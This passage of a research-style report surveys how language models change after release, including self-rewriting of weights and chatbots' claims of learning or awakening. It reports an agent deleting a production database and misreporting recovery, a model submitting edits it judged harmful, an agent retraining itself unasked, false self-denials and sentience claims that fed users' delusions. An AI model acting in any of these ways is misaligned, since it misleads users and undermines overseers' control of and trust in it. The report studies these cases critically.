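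Arguably, none of these models has changed, and each is simply responding to different text. The experiments support this view. GPT-4o solved only 19% of the puzzles with the longer prompt and empty notes, so the tendency to do sums by hand was still in its weights. The improvements also work with other models. When Ren, Rong and colleagues took the code that ELITE had developed with DeepSeek and ran it with Qwen, it did better on all three benchmarks than the code from DGM or HGM, so at least part of the improvement must be in the code.

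The reply is that people use the whole system, which now has a lasting rule that it wrote itself. This argument is strongest for agents that edit their own code. Cai and colleagues argue that a model has to reread a note each time and may not follow it, especially when there are many notes, whereas code runs whether or not the model remembers it. An agent that rewrites its message-routing code has changed more than the model's input.

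The model and the text are harder to separate when the text is a note, because a note works only if the model can use it. Suzgun and colleagues got mixed results when they gave larger models' notes to smaller models. The heuristic for solving the puzzles therefore depends on both the saved program and GPT-4o's ability to recognise when to run it.

Saving a note doesn't put a new rule into the model's weights, which the strict sense set out at the start requires, so I think the sceptic is right about the model. But the note can change how the assistant acts in a later session, so I think the reply is right about the system as a whole. For many users, that is the change that matters.

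A system that writes its own heuristics may also depend on people to judge them. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO stored its heuristics as data and could rewrite and test them, but Ren, Chen and colleagues point out that it relied heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove heuristics that led nowhere. Costa similarly rolled back his model's rules, and ELITE needs checks that its designers wrote. In Dynamic Cheatsheet, GPT-4o chose which heuristics to keep without such help, which let it master the Game of 24 but made it worse at engineering questions.

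## Models that change their own weights

When GPT-4o saved a program for the Game of 24, its weights did not change. Other systems change a model's weights after release, and some let the model choose what to train on. Most of these systems use gradient descent, the procedure that originally trained the model. In a November 2026 experiment, a model edited its weights by writing code, without training.

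### Training on a single problem

In test-time training, a program briefly trains a model on the problem it is about to answer, has it answer with the altered weights, and then restores the original ones. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024), Akyürek, Damani and colleagues at MIT tried this on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids. The model has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of every pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

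A few pairs provide very little training data, so the researchers created more. From pairs A, B and C, they could build one exercise in which the model saw A and B and had to solve C, another in which it saw A and C and had to solve B, and so on. They also rotated and flipped the grids and swapped their colours. For each puzzle, they trained a separate LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, on up to 250 of these exercises.

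On 80 puzzles, test-time training raised the accuracy of a model with one billion weights about sixfold. The baseline was the same model with the same pairs in its context, so the training improved on in-context learning alone. The increase was sixfold partly because the model's initial accuracy was very low. A model with eight billion weights solved 36% of the puzzles without test-time training, so its accuracy could not have tripled. On the public validation set of 400 puzzles, the larger model reached 53.0% with test-time training. Combined with a system that writes programs, it reached 61.9%, about the average human score.

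The method also improved accuracy on language tasks, though by less. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, accuracy rose from 50.5% with ten examples in the prompt to 57.8% after training on those examples.

Part of the gain on ARC came from what the researchers knew about the puzzles. The small model solved 16 fewer puzzles without the rotations, flips and colour swaps, which only help because a rotated puzzle still follows the same kind of rule. It also solved seven fewer when all the puzzles shared one adapter, which suggests that training on one puzzle interfered with others. Separate adapters prevented this interference but also kept the model from carrying over anything it learned from one puzzle to the next.

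### A model that writes its own training material

Akyürek and colleagues chose the exercises and the training settings themselves. Some of the same researchers then left those choices to the model, in a system called SEAL. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, call what the model writes a self-edit, although it contains training material and doesn't directly specify any weights. To teach the model facts from a passage, SEAL works as follows:

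1. The model reads the passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it.
2. A program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the passage and these statements.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without having it in the context.
4. The program compares the results of several self-edits and trains the model to write more like the best one.

The fourth step is reinforcement learning, with a reward for self-edits that improve the model. Over time, the model should get better at writing material that it can learn from. In simplified notation:

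θ′ = fine-tune(θ, self-edit)

reward = 1 if θ′ answers better than θ, and 0 otherwise

For facts, only the best self-edit for each passage earned the reward. The researchers tested SEAL on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, using encyclopedia passages with ready-made questions. They compared it with training on the passage alone, on statements the model had written before the reinforcement learning, and on statements written by OpenAI's larger GPT-4.1.

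| Training material | Accuracy after one passage | Accuracy after 200 passages together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's own statements, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's statements | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and the model's own statements, after reinforcement learning (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

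Training on the passage alone achieved almost nothing, but training on restatements of it helped a lot. About half of SEAL's gain on single passages, and about three quarters of its gain with 200 passages, appeared before the model had learned to write better self-edits. SEAL's lead of 0.7 points over GPT-4.1 on single passages is too small to mean much, but it is striking that a model with seven billion weights matched GPT-4.1 at writing material for its own training.

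For ARC puzzles, the model made each self-edit by choosing from a menu of rotations, flips and training settings. After reinforcement learning, 72.5% of the self-edits led to a correct answer, up from 20%. With only examples in its context, the model solved none of the puzzles. The test was very small, with eight puzzles and five self-edits for each, so 72.5% is 29 out of 40. The researchers had also picked puzzles that the model could solve with settings chosen by people, and those settings succeeded every time.

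Zweiger and colleagues published SEAL at NeurIPS 2025, a peer-reviewed conference. The model does more here than in test-time training, because it writes the training material and sometimes picks the training settings. It doesn't judge whether the change was an improvement. SEAL needs questions and answers from outside to do that, and the researchers list this requirement as a limitation.

### Forgetting

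The changes SEAL makes can last, so they can cause catastrophic forgetting, which temporary changes avoid. When Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits for one passage after another, the model gradually got worse at questions about the earlier passages. Titans limits this problem by confining its updates to a small module. The model trained with SEAL didn't collapse completely, but nothing in SEAL's reward discouraged forgetting.

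The simplest remedy is rehearsal, which mixes samples of earlier material into each new round of training. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) taught a model one set of facts and then updated it five more times. Without rehearsal, the model kept 19.3% of what it had learned from the first set, and with rehearsal, 84.8%. But learning also became harder. Over six updates to a larger model, recall of newly taught facts fell from about 76% at the first update to 38% at the last, even though the model retained older facts well.

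Their method is also meant to change a model without changing its released file. To save space, developers often store each weight in four bits, rounded to one of 16 levels. In-cell learning changes each weight so little that it would still round to the same level. The update is a separate file, and removing it restores the released model exactly.

Google's Nested Learning, announced in November 2025, deals with forgetting through the model's design. Different parts of the model update at different speeds, so some can adapt quickly while others preserve older knowledge. Google tried this in an experimental model called Hope, which builds on the Titans design.

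### Writing a statement and writing a behaviour

A model may retain what it has learned without being able to use it. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026) compared two ways of putting the same rule into a model's weights.

The rules concerned groups of three whole numbers. To take an invented example, a rule might be that the numbers must increase. Saka first trained Qwen3-8B on a sentence stating the rule, repeated 20 times. The model could then recite the rule perfectly, but it did no better than chance when judging whether new groups of numbers followed it.

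Saka then trained the model on judgments. The program put the rule in the prompt and recorded how the model judged a set of fresh examples. It then removed the rule from the prompt and adjusted the weights until the model gave the same judgments without it. This worked almost as well as keeping the rule in the prompt. The measure is the probability that the model rates a random group that follows the rule higher than one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.50.

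| How the model got the rule | Score on new examples |
| --- | --- |
| The rule in the prompt | 0.88 |
| Training on the sentence | 0.50 |
| Training on the model's own judgments | 0.86 |

The prompt score for the sentence experiment was slightly lower, at 0.85, because Saka ran it on a different number of games. In a larger test with 100 games each, training on judgments brought two models to 0.83 and 0.88, within 0.01 of their scores with the rule in the prompt.

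A model can learn to state a rule without learning a heuristic that follows it. For example, a chatbot trained on the sentence "I don't use em dashes" might learn to say this but keep using them. Training it on text without em dashes would be more promising.

Training on sentences also did more damage. After Saka had written 30 facts into Qwen3-4B this way, its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 86.5% to 48.5%. About 24 of the 38 lost points came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from worse reasoning. Training Qwen3-8B on judgments changed the weights more but lowered its score on the same test by at most 1.5 points. But a more aggressive version, trained on correct answers, learned its rule almost perfectly and became much worse at following a different rule in the prompt.

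These rules are very simple, and a model that learns from its own judgments can't easily go beyond them. On a real task, matching court decisions to legal holdings, Qwen3-8B scored 69.0% before training and 65.5% after training on its own judgments. Training on 1,024 correct answers raised it to 77.5%. In every case, Saka's program decided when to train and on what.

Saka also tested fast weights, a small set of weights that a program updates while the model reads. After every 128 tokens, the program took one step of gradient descent on the text the model had just read, and it reset the weights at the start of each document. This made Qwen3-1.7B better at predicting the rest of each of the 98 test books, by 7% on average. On a sample of 20 books, the model with fast weights and 2,000 tokens of context did better than the unmodified model with 32,000 tokens.

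But the fast weights didn't help models remember what a document contained. On one test of finding information in texts of about 4,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B scored 84% with the whole text in its context and 32% with only the last 2,000 tokens. After a program had updated its fast weights on the whole text, it scored 31%. Saka concludes that the updates capture vocabulary and style. A user who noticed that such a model had started to sound like the document might wrongly assume it had also learned the contents.

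### A model that edits its own weights

In all these systems, gradient descent works out how much each weight should change. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, blocked gradient descent and had a model work this out by reasoning, which they call self-rewriting. Their editor and edited model started with the same weights, whereas another group had used a very capable model to edit a much smaller one in slightly earlier work.

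The main experiments used Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. The researchers told it that the weights were its own and asked it to get better at competition mathematics by changing them. It received its graded answers to 256 practice problems and was told how often it had run out of tokens. It could write Python code to read and replace weights, and was allowed up to 20 test runs. Each run either compared answers with and without an edit or returned the model's activations on chosen texts.

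The researchers also supplied helper functions. The most important one weakens a chosen direction in a layer's output:

W_new = W − α u uᵀW

Here W is a matrix of weights, u is a vector of length one, and α is the fraction to remove. If u = (1, 0) and α = 0.05, an output of (3, 4) becomes (2.85, 4). The part along u shrinks by 5% and the rest stays the same.

During a session, the model reasoned with its original weights, and its edits affected only the test runs. It was therefore editing a copy of itself, which could replace the original afterwards.

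### What the model diagnosed

In one early session, the researchers limited answers to 4,096 tokens. The model ran out of tokens on 80.5% of the practice problems, but 96% of the answers it completed were correct. It wrote that its reasoning was "sound" but that it was too verbose or failed to reach a conclusion efficiently.

It then took the difference between its average activations on finished and unfinished answers as the direction u. It began with late layers, where the difference was largest, but weakening the direction there mostly made the results worse. It next tried layer 8, an early layer, where it removed 5% of the direction. All three of its tests of this edit were positive, so it submitted the edit.

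Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3% on 490 problems that no session had used, with eight answers to each. The researchers had specified this test in advance, and the result barely passed their threshold for statistical significance.

They then changed the procedure and ran eight more sessions, again with a limit of 4,096 tokens during practice. The model could now test up to four edits side by side. If it kept an edit, a program tested that edit on 256 reserved problems that the model couldn't read. The model saw the result and decided whether to submit or withdraw the edit. It submitted an edit in three sessions and withdrew in the other five.

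| Session | The edit | Change on reserved problems | Decision | Accuracy on 490 unseen problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Raised the time-step bias by 3.0 in seven layers | +2.5 points | Submitted | 57.8% |
| 2 | Subtracted five times a measured direction in the last layer | +6.6 points | Submitted | 61.3% |
| 3 | None kept | No test | Withdrew | No test |
| 4 | None kept | No test | Withdrew | No test |
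| 5 | Changed a decay rate in one layer | +0.2 points | Withdrew | No test |
| 6 | Changed decay rates in nine layers | +0.2 points | Withdrew | No test |
| 7 | None kept | No test | Withdrew | No test |
| 8 | Raised the time-step bias by 0.5 in 48 layers | +2.5 points | Submitted | 63.8% |

The edit from session 8 made the model 6.6 points more accurate than the original, and the edit from session 2 made it 4.0 points more accurate. Those gains are unlikely to be due to chance, but the gain of about half a point from session 1 could easily be.

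Session 8's edit is also simple. Most layers of Qwen3.5 use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the text so far, and the time-step bias affects how fast that summary fades. The model's own explanation is that faster fading stops long reasoning from getting stuck. This is plausible, but a higher score doesn't prove it.

### Where the gain came from

On the 490 unseen problems, the limit was 16,384 tokens per answer, and an answer counted as wrong if the model was still reasoning at the limit. The original model ran out of tokens on 33.6% of its answers. With session 8's edit this fell to 26.1%, and with session 2's to 28.8%.

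The edited models improved almost entirely because they finished more of their answers. The original model finished 66.4% of its answers and got 57.2% right, so about 86% of its finished answers were correct. With session 8's edit, it finished 73.9% and got 63.8% right, which is again about 86%. The figure for session 2 is also 86%.

This is still useful, since users and companies often limit how long a model may think. But it doesn't show that the model became better at mathematics. Only 5.6% of the original model's answers ended in a loop of repeated text, so most of those that ran out of tokens weren't stuck in a loop. A higher token limit might have let many of them finish without any edit, though it would have used more computation.

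In this report's terms, the edits changed a heuristic for when to stop reasoning. The change resembles Cursor's retraining of Tab, which made that model better at deciding when to make a suggestion. The original Qwen3.5 already stopped reasoning in most cases, but the edited model did so more often, with no instruction in the context.

### How much of this the model did itself

The model, rather than a person or an optimiser, chose which layers to edit, how to edit them and by how much. It therefore designed more of the change itself than a model does in SEAL or test-time training.

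The researchers still did a great deal. They set the task, chose the practice problems, and used the first message to draw attention to the unfinished answers. The edits from the 4,096-token session and session 2 have the same form as the helper function the researchers supplied. Session 8's edit has a different form, so it is better evidence that the model could find a useful kind of edit without such a hint. The check on reserved problems probably also kept weak edits out, since the model withdrew both edits that scored close to zero on it.

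Each of the eight sessions began from the original weights, so session 8's edit replaced session 2's instead of building on it. Fan and colleagues write that accuracy only rose over the sessions, but this doesn't mean the model kept building on its own improvements. Even in a random order, the three submitted edits would have had a one in six chance of going from worst to best. Whether an edited model could improve itself again is an open question.

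The paper is also a preprint, only weeks old as of December 2026, so other groups have had little time to repeat the work. The researchers did report all eight sessions, including the five without a submitted edit, as well as two sessions under an earlier version of the procedure that also produced none.

They also gave the model a different kind of task, repairing a known fault. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model with random noise, after which the copy solved none of 200 problems. They told the undamaged model only that some values in its copy were corrupt. The undamaged model compared the largest weight in each matrix it checked with the typical one, and found a ratio of 1,397 in one matrix and no more than about 162 in the others. It then capped extreme values in that matrix and 19 others, after which the copy solved 33.0% of the problems, compared with 58.5%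 for the undamaged model.

Capping the damaged matrix alone would have given 55.0%, so the model found the fault but weakened its repair by also changing 19 undamaged matrices. The repair carried over to image problems, which the session had never used. On six sets of them, the copy's score rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model. Still, the noise was so extreme that the damage was easy to spot. With noise less than a third as strong, the model worked about as well as usual, so a subtler fault would have needed a different test.

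### The smaller models

Fan and colleagues ran the same task on smaller members of the Qwen3.5 family. None of them improved.

The model with two billion weights never made an edit. Nine in ten of its attempts to run code failed, and it once described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The model with four billion weights made random changes and tested them 17 times. The edited version solved none of the problems in any test, but the model kept adding edits until it had changed 240 sets of weights, then undid them all at the end.

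The model with nine billion weights did the most harm, reducing its accuracy on unseen problems from 47.5% to zero. It mostly added noise to its last layers, and tested the results only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests couldn't reveal any loss of accuracy. It submitted its changes even though it had concluded that they had made things worse or had no effect.

The researchers conclude that the ability to rewrite oneself emerges with scale. The evidence is thin, because each smaller model had only one complete session on its own weights, while the largest had ten. At the token limit that all four sizes shared, the largest model didn't improve itself either, and it withdrew its edit when a broader test failed to support it. It differed from the others most clearly in acting on its test results. This matters for safety as well as performance, because the nine-billion-parameter model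 would have destroyed itself in an afternoon if it had been given control of its own weights.

Fan and colleagues recommend that a person confirm every edited model before anyone uses it. People started every session in their experiments, so the experiments didn't test whether a model would try to edit itself without a request. Irregular, an AI security company, reported in September 2026 that an agent had retrained the model it ran on without being asked.

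### Why chatbots don't update themselves this way

Forgetting is one obstacle. Learning Saka's 30 facts lowered a maths score by 38 points, and a popular chatbot might encounter millions of new facts a day. Rehearsal helps, but it requires storing the older material and paying to train on it again.

Computing time is another limitation. Zweiger and colleagues needed 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate each self-edit. One round of their reinforcement learning on facts used 50 passages with five self-edits each, which would take two to three hours on a single machine evaluating them one at a time. Fast weights require much less computation, but Saka still measured 34% to 49% more processing time than for the same model with frozen weights. Each of the self-rewriting sessions behind the largest gains took a few hours on a single graphics processor. That is practical for a single model that many people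 then use, but not for every conversation.

Keeping one user's corrections out of other users' chats would require storing separate weights for each user. In Saka's experiments on Qwen3-8B, the writable part of the model had 453 million weights. At two bytes per weight, that is about 0.9 gigabytes per person, or roughly 450 million gigabytes for the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week in April 2025. Small adapters would need far less space, but the servers would have to load the right one for every chat. A saved note of a few hundred words is still much smaller than an adapter and easier to delete.

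Testing may be the hardest problem. Liu and colleagues argue that the main drawback of updating a released model is the loss of certification, since every benchmark report and safety review refers to one exact set of weights. In-cell learning makes it possible to restore those weights, but the updated model is still a different model, and they don't claim that the earlier tests apply to it. OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o and still missed the model's sycophancy. If the weights changed after every conversation, there would be no stable version to test.

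### The predictions for 2026

In late 2025, some AI researchers predicted that 2026 would bring a solution to continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after its release without losing what it already knows. Research advanced during the year, but by December 2026 no major chatbot was publicly known to change its own weights in response to a user's conversation while it was still going on.

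OpenAI's help pages from October and November 2026 describe ChatGPT's memory as information it uses when it replies, and training on conversations as a separate process. Fan and colleagues likewise begin their November paper by stating that a language model is trained once and then frozen. A company could update weights during use without announcing it, but the cost makes this unlikely at the scale of ChatGPT or Claude.

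The prediction was therefore wrong about chatbots. Cursor's Composer came closer to it, receiving new weights as often as every five hours, but Cursor chose the rewards, ran the training and tested each version before releasing it.

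## Chatbots that say they have learned or changed

Chatbots often tell users that they have learned from a conversation, though their weights almost certainly did not change. Some claim to have woken up or evolved, and others deny having memories they do have. For a few of these statements, a log, a recording or the company's explanation shows what happened.

### Promises to do better next time

*ChatGPT-4 and the Illusion of Learning*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a user who repeatedly asked ChatGPT to say so whenever it couldn't open a document from a link. ChatGPT replied with assurances such as "I'll improve next time" but kept making the same mistake. The post includes no transcript, so readers can't check the details.

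The post is also odd evidence because the user had ChatGPT write it. Its claim that ChatGPT can't keep a user's feedback beyond a single interaction is therefore another chatbot statement about its own workings, and it is false when ChatGPT's memory is on. The user had no better reason to believe this claim than ChatGPT's earlier claim that it could learn, which they had stopped believing.

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue in a paper on chatbot apologies that a morally serious apology requires linguistic and moral agency. Keeping a promise to improve also requires somewhere to store the correction, so a chatbot may repeat its mistake in the next session if the software saved nothing from the last one.

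A correction may not even work within the same conversation. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) notes that when a chatbot admits an error, it often makes another straight away. *Feedback Friction* (2025) tested this by repeatedly giving models high-quality feedback on a range of reasoning tasks. Their scores consistently levelled off below what they could in theory have reached, and the researchers couldn't establish why.

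A chatbot's promise to do better next time can be true if its software lets it save notes for later tasks. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026), the system prompt tells the model to take notes on "what to improve for next time" whenever a user gives feedback on a text. After scoring 0 out of 10 on one task, the model created a file of guidelines for later tasks. When later feedback contradicted a note, the model replaced "avoid experimental language" with "embrace lexical anarchy".

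### Wrong accounts of what had just happened

In September 2024, several people reported that ChatGPT had started a conversation with them. In one case, it asked how the user's first week at high school had gone. When the user asked whether it had messaged first, ChatGPT said yes, and later added that it could now follow up on earlier conversations. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says ChatGPT messaging first was a bug, not a new feature*, OpenAI traced the problem to user messages that hadn't sent properly and appeared blank. ChatGPT had replied to these, sometimes drawing on its saved memory.

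ChatGPT's "yes" was a reasonable reading of a conversation in which the user seemed to have written nothing. The user had real evidence that something unusual had happened, but ChatGPT wrongly explained it by inventing a new ability that fitted the question.

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a production database. The user, Jason Lemkin, said the agent told him a rollback couldn't restore the data, but the rollback worked when he tried it. He also had the agent write an apology to Replit's support staff. Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, argues that forcing a model to admit a mistake is a really bad idea. The apology couldn't show why the agent had deleted the database, and it became part of the context for everything the agent did next.

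Chatbots also make false denials. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted on X in the first person as Musk. When people asked about it, Grok insisted that a screenshot of the post was fake. A Spitfire News journalist had a screen recording showing that the post was real, according to *Now Grok is lying about its own posts*. Grok probably didn't have the earlier post in its context, in which case it had no way to check what it had written.

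In August 2026, a developer who runs a language model with an external memory told it about having finished a course in AI safety. The model answered that it hadn't known this and had no memory of earlier conversations. The developer logs every prompt, and in this one the software had included a message about the course that the developer had sent six days earlier, so a missing record can't explain the denial. About twenty hours later, the same system brought up its stored memories without anyone asking.

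The developer searched 88 calls that contained stored memories and found one such denial, though the search may have missed others. The denial was correct in a narrow sense, since the model itself keeps nothing between calls. The model may have overlooked the memories at the end of a long prompt or produced a stock chatbot phrase. The log can't show which explanation is correct, but it does show that the information was available to the model.

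### Chatbots that claim to have awakened

In 2025, many users came to believe that a long conversation had turned their chatbot into a conscious being. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists typical signs, such as a chatbot choosing a name for itself, often "Nova", and expressing gratitude or spiritual bliss about its new identity.

According to the essay, a model trained to predict text becomes very good at inferring what sort of person is writing, and further training rewards replies people like. If a user asks leading questions about consciousness, the model infers that the user wants to talk to a newly awakened machine and replies as one. The essay quotes a person who had a psychotic episode after adopting the working hypothesis that the chatbot was conscious. This person later recognised that leading questions had produced leading answers.

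For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Lopez looked through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts and found chatbot characters with very similar interests: spirals, recursion, their self-awareness, and helping more such characters to appear. Lopez calls them spiral personas. Almost none appeared before January 2025, and their number grew rapidly from the start of April, mostly among GPT-4o users.

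The timing suggests that OpenAI's product changes contributed to the surge. Lopez suspects an update to GPT-4o on 27 March more than the sycophantic update in late April, which came after the surge had begun. Users credited the memory feature of 10 April, but that also seems slightly too late to have started the surge. These dates come from public posts, which may have appeared some time after the conversations they describe, so they aren't enough to establish the cause with any confidence.

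In a small experiment, Lopez gave GPT-5 a few of the short "seed" prompts that users share and that are supposed to awaken a chatbot. The expected kind of persona appeared about half the time. A persona that appears after one prompt can't have needed months of growth in a user's account, so the seed selected a persona that the weights could already produce.

Users also keep what Lopez calls spores, files that describe a persona well enough for it to continue in a new chat or even in another company's model. The persona lasts because someone saves the text and supplies it again, as with the saved notes that assistants write. The model also contributes by writing much of the material and sometimes suggesting a move to another model.

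Lopez considers whether the personas are friends, parasites or enemies, and thinks the most likely answer is that most are unintentional parasites. On this view, they reinforce users' false beliefs, which happens to make users spread the personas. One commenter objects that the analogy leaves out what the users believe. Someone who thinks a conscious being is in trouble has an ordinary reason to post its messages, so misguided altruism explains the spread without any parasite. I find this more convincing as an account of the users' motives, though it doesn't explain why the personas resemble each other so closely. *Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, similarly complains that people had mostly used the parasite analogy to describe the phenomenon and had not yet predicted anything with it.

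### What later studies found in the conversations

The essays rely mostly on public posts. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) analyzes the private conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages, and four fifths of the chats were with GPT-4o. The researchers used a Google model to label the messages and checked a sample themselves.

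The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and did so at least once in 18 of the 19 logs. They were 2.3 times as likely as usual to claim or imply sentience in the three messages after a user treated them as a person, and 3.9 times as likely in the three after a user expressed romantic interest.

This fits the explanation that the user's framing produces the claim but doesn't prove that explanation, because an intense conversation makes both kinds of message more likely. The Google model's labels matched the researchers' about 78% of the time. The 19 people were not typical users, so the figures don't measure how often chatbots claim sentience in general.

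A chatbot's claim that it has changed can reinforce itself. In one log, a user asked a chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into many conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot told the user that the message had caused "emergent behavior". In a sense it had, since the message was in the chatbot's context each time.

In an experiment reported in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had the model Kimi K2 play a troubled or conspiracy-minded user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, half with GPT-4o and half with GPT-5. For conversations in ChatGPT's own interface, they used temporary chats so that one conversation couldn't influence the next. GPT-4o showed about three times as much sycophancy, escalation, reinforcement of delusions and harmful advice per turn as GPT-5. Neither model had any history with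 the user, so this difference must come from the weights, the hidden instructions or other parts of the product.

### Where the statements come from

A model trained on human writing can apologise for a mistake and promise to improve, or claim to have become self-aware, when the conversation calls for it, because people often write the former and fictional machines often do the latter. In the early days of these chatbots, One Useful Thing's *How to Get an AI to Lie to You* warned that asking one about itself begins "a creative writing exercise".

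Developers also train how models describe themselves. MIT Technology Review, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior*, reports that OpenAI has trained a model to write "confessions," in which the model explains how it did a task and usually admits to bad behavior. This may well make self-reports more accurate. But it also means that a new style of self-report can come from training and needn't indicate new self-knowledge.

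Hidden instructions can quickly change how a chatbot describes itself. In July 2025, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that this appeared to stem from a weekend update to its system prompt, which included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the instruction the following Tuesday. The reported instruction did not mention what Grok should call itself, so an instruction can affect a model's self-description indirectly.

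xAI had confirmed a simpler case that February. An employee had added an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, as Fortune (2025) reported, and the company removed it after users found it in the published prompt.

A chatbot may also deny that it can learn because it was instructed to. Anthropic's published system prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, instructed it to tell dissatisfied users that it couldn't retain or learn from the current conversation. This was a fair description of the weights, but a user could easily take it to mean that correcting Claude was pointless. It would also have misled many users after Anthropic gave Claude a memory later that year.

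Saved memory can lead a chatbot to say that it has learned or changed. If a chatbot saves a note that it has "evolved" with a user, the note appears in later sessions, and the chatbot may repeat it as though it remembered evolving.

Finally, a chatbot's statement about itself could be caused by the internal state it describes. Researchers have tested for this in the laboratory, but an ordinary chat can't show whether it is happening. When Grok kept bringing up an unrelated political topic in 2025, it told the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci that someone had changed its prompt and produced the supposed text of the change. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* warned against trusting this account. Two computer scientists also suspected the prompt, because editing it is a very quick way to change a chatbot's output. Their reasoning was better evidence than Grok's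 statement, even though both pointed to the same cause.

Probability makes the general point precise. A statement S should change someone's estimate that a chatbot has learned only by the ratio in this formula:

odds of learning after S = odds before S × P(S | it learned) / P(S | it did not learn)

Suppose a chatbot says "I've learned from this" after 90% of corrections, whether or not the software saves anything. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so the statement is no evidence of whether anything was saved. The same is true of "I cannot learn" if a chatbot always says it.

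### Testing a claimed change in fresh sessions

A user can get better evidence by ignoring what the chatbot says about itself and counting what it does. Suppose ChatGPT tells a user that it has learned to ask a question before giving advice. The test goes like this:

1. Write down the supposed habit before starting, in terms that a stranger could apply. "Asks at least one question before its first piece of advice" will do, but "understands me better" won't.
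2. Write 20 requests for advice that don't mention the habit.
3. Put each request into a new chat with memory on, and into a temporary chat without personalisation. Use the same model and settings, and alternate between the two kinds of chat on the same day.
4. Copy the answers into one file, remove anything that shows which chat they came from, and shuffle them.
5. Have someone else count the answers that show the habit, then match them to the two kinds of chat.

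ChatGPT's personalised temporary chats are convenient for the half of the test with memory on. The written definition matters because people disagree about vaguer qualities. When Kirgis and colleagues had two assistants rate the same replies for qualities such as sycophancy, the two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.41.

Say the habit appears in 14 of the 20 chats with memory and 5 of the 20 without. The rates are 70% and 25%, a difference of 45 percentage points. With so few chats, some of that could be chance. The usual formula for a 95% interval is:

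difference ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of chats. This gives:

0.45 ± 1.96 × √[(0.70 × 0.30)/20 + (0.25 × 0.75)/20] = 0.45 ± 0.28

The interval therefore runs from about 17 to 73 points. Memory very probably makes the habit more common, but the interval is too wide to establish whether the effect is modest or huge. The formula is only approximate for samples this small. A method better suited to them, which combines a separate interval for each rate, gives about 14 to 66 points and leads to the same conclusion.

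Smaller effects take many more chats to detect. If the counts were 12 and 9, the difference would be 15 points and the interval would run from −16 to 46, so the user couldn't tell whether memory had any effect. Reliably detecting a true difference of that size would take about 170 chats of each kind.

### What each result points to

| New chats with memory | New chats without memory | Most likely explanation |
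| --- | --- | --- |
| Habit common | Habit rare | Saved text, such as a memory or a custom instruction |
| Habit common | Habit common | The model's default behaviour, which may be old or may come from a recent update |
| Habit rare | Habit rare | The context of the original chat, or chance |
| Habit rare | Habit common | Saved text that discourages the habit |

The worked example fits the first row, although the habit also appeared in a quarter of the chats without memory. The model could already ask a question before giving advice, and saved information made it do so more often. The user could then delete or switch off one source at a time, such as custom instructions, to find out which one caused the increase.

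If the habit is common in both kinds of chat, old answers to similar requests can help show whether the model had it all along. The user can also ask a friend who has never discussed the habit to run the same requests without memory. If the friend gets the same result, the habit isn't specific to the user's account.

If the habit is common for the user with memory turned off but rare for the friend, something other than the visible memory settings differs between the accounts. Separate weights for each user would explain this, but so would more ordinary differences, such as different subscriptions or a new version that OpenAI is testing on some users.

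Running the test in one day reduces the risk that an update affects one half more than the other, but it can't exclude a silent update between the original conversation and the test. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 through OpenAI's API in October 2025 and compared the results with those of an earlier project that had used the same 14 opening prompts in August. In August, the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour (such as pushing back). In October, the proportions were roughly reversed, though the model's name in the API was the same. Different teams ran the tests, so a difference in procedure may have contributed, but the results for GPT-4o barely changed.

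The test's result also applies only to the product in which the user runs it. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the chat interface as through the API. Someone who heard the claim in the ChatGPT app should therefore test it there, even though a program could run hundreds of API sessions overnight.

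## Tests of whether models can describe their learned behaviour

Researchers fine-tune a model to behave in a known way and then ask it what it does. They can then check its answer, whereas a user who hears a chatbot claim a new habit rarely knows which habits it had before. Models often name a broad tendency correctly when the question hints at it. They do much worse when the question is open, and their explanations of how they reached a particular answer can be wrong.

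### Naming a trained-in habit

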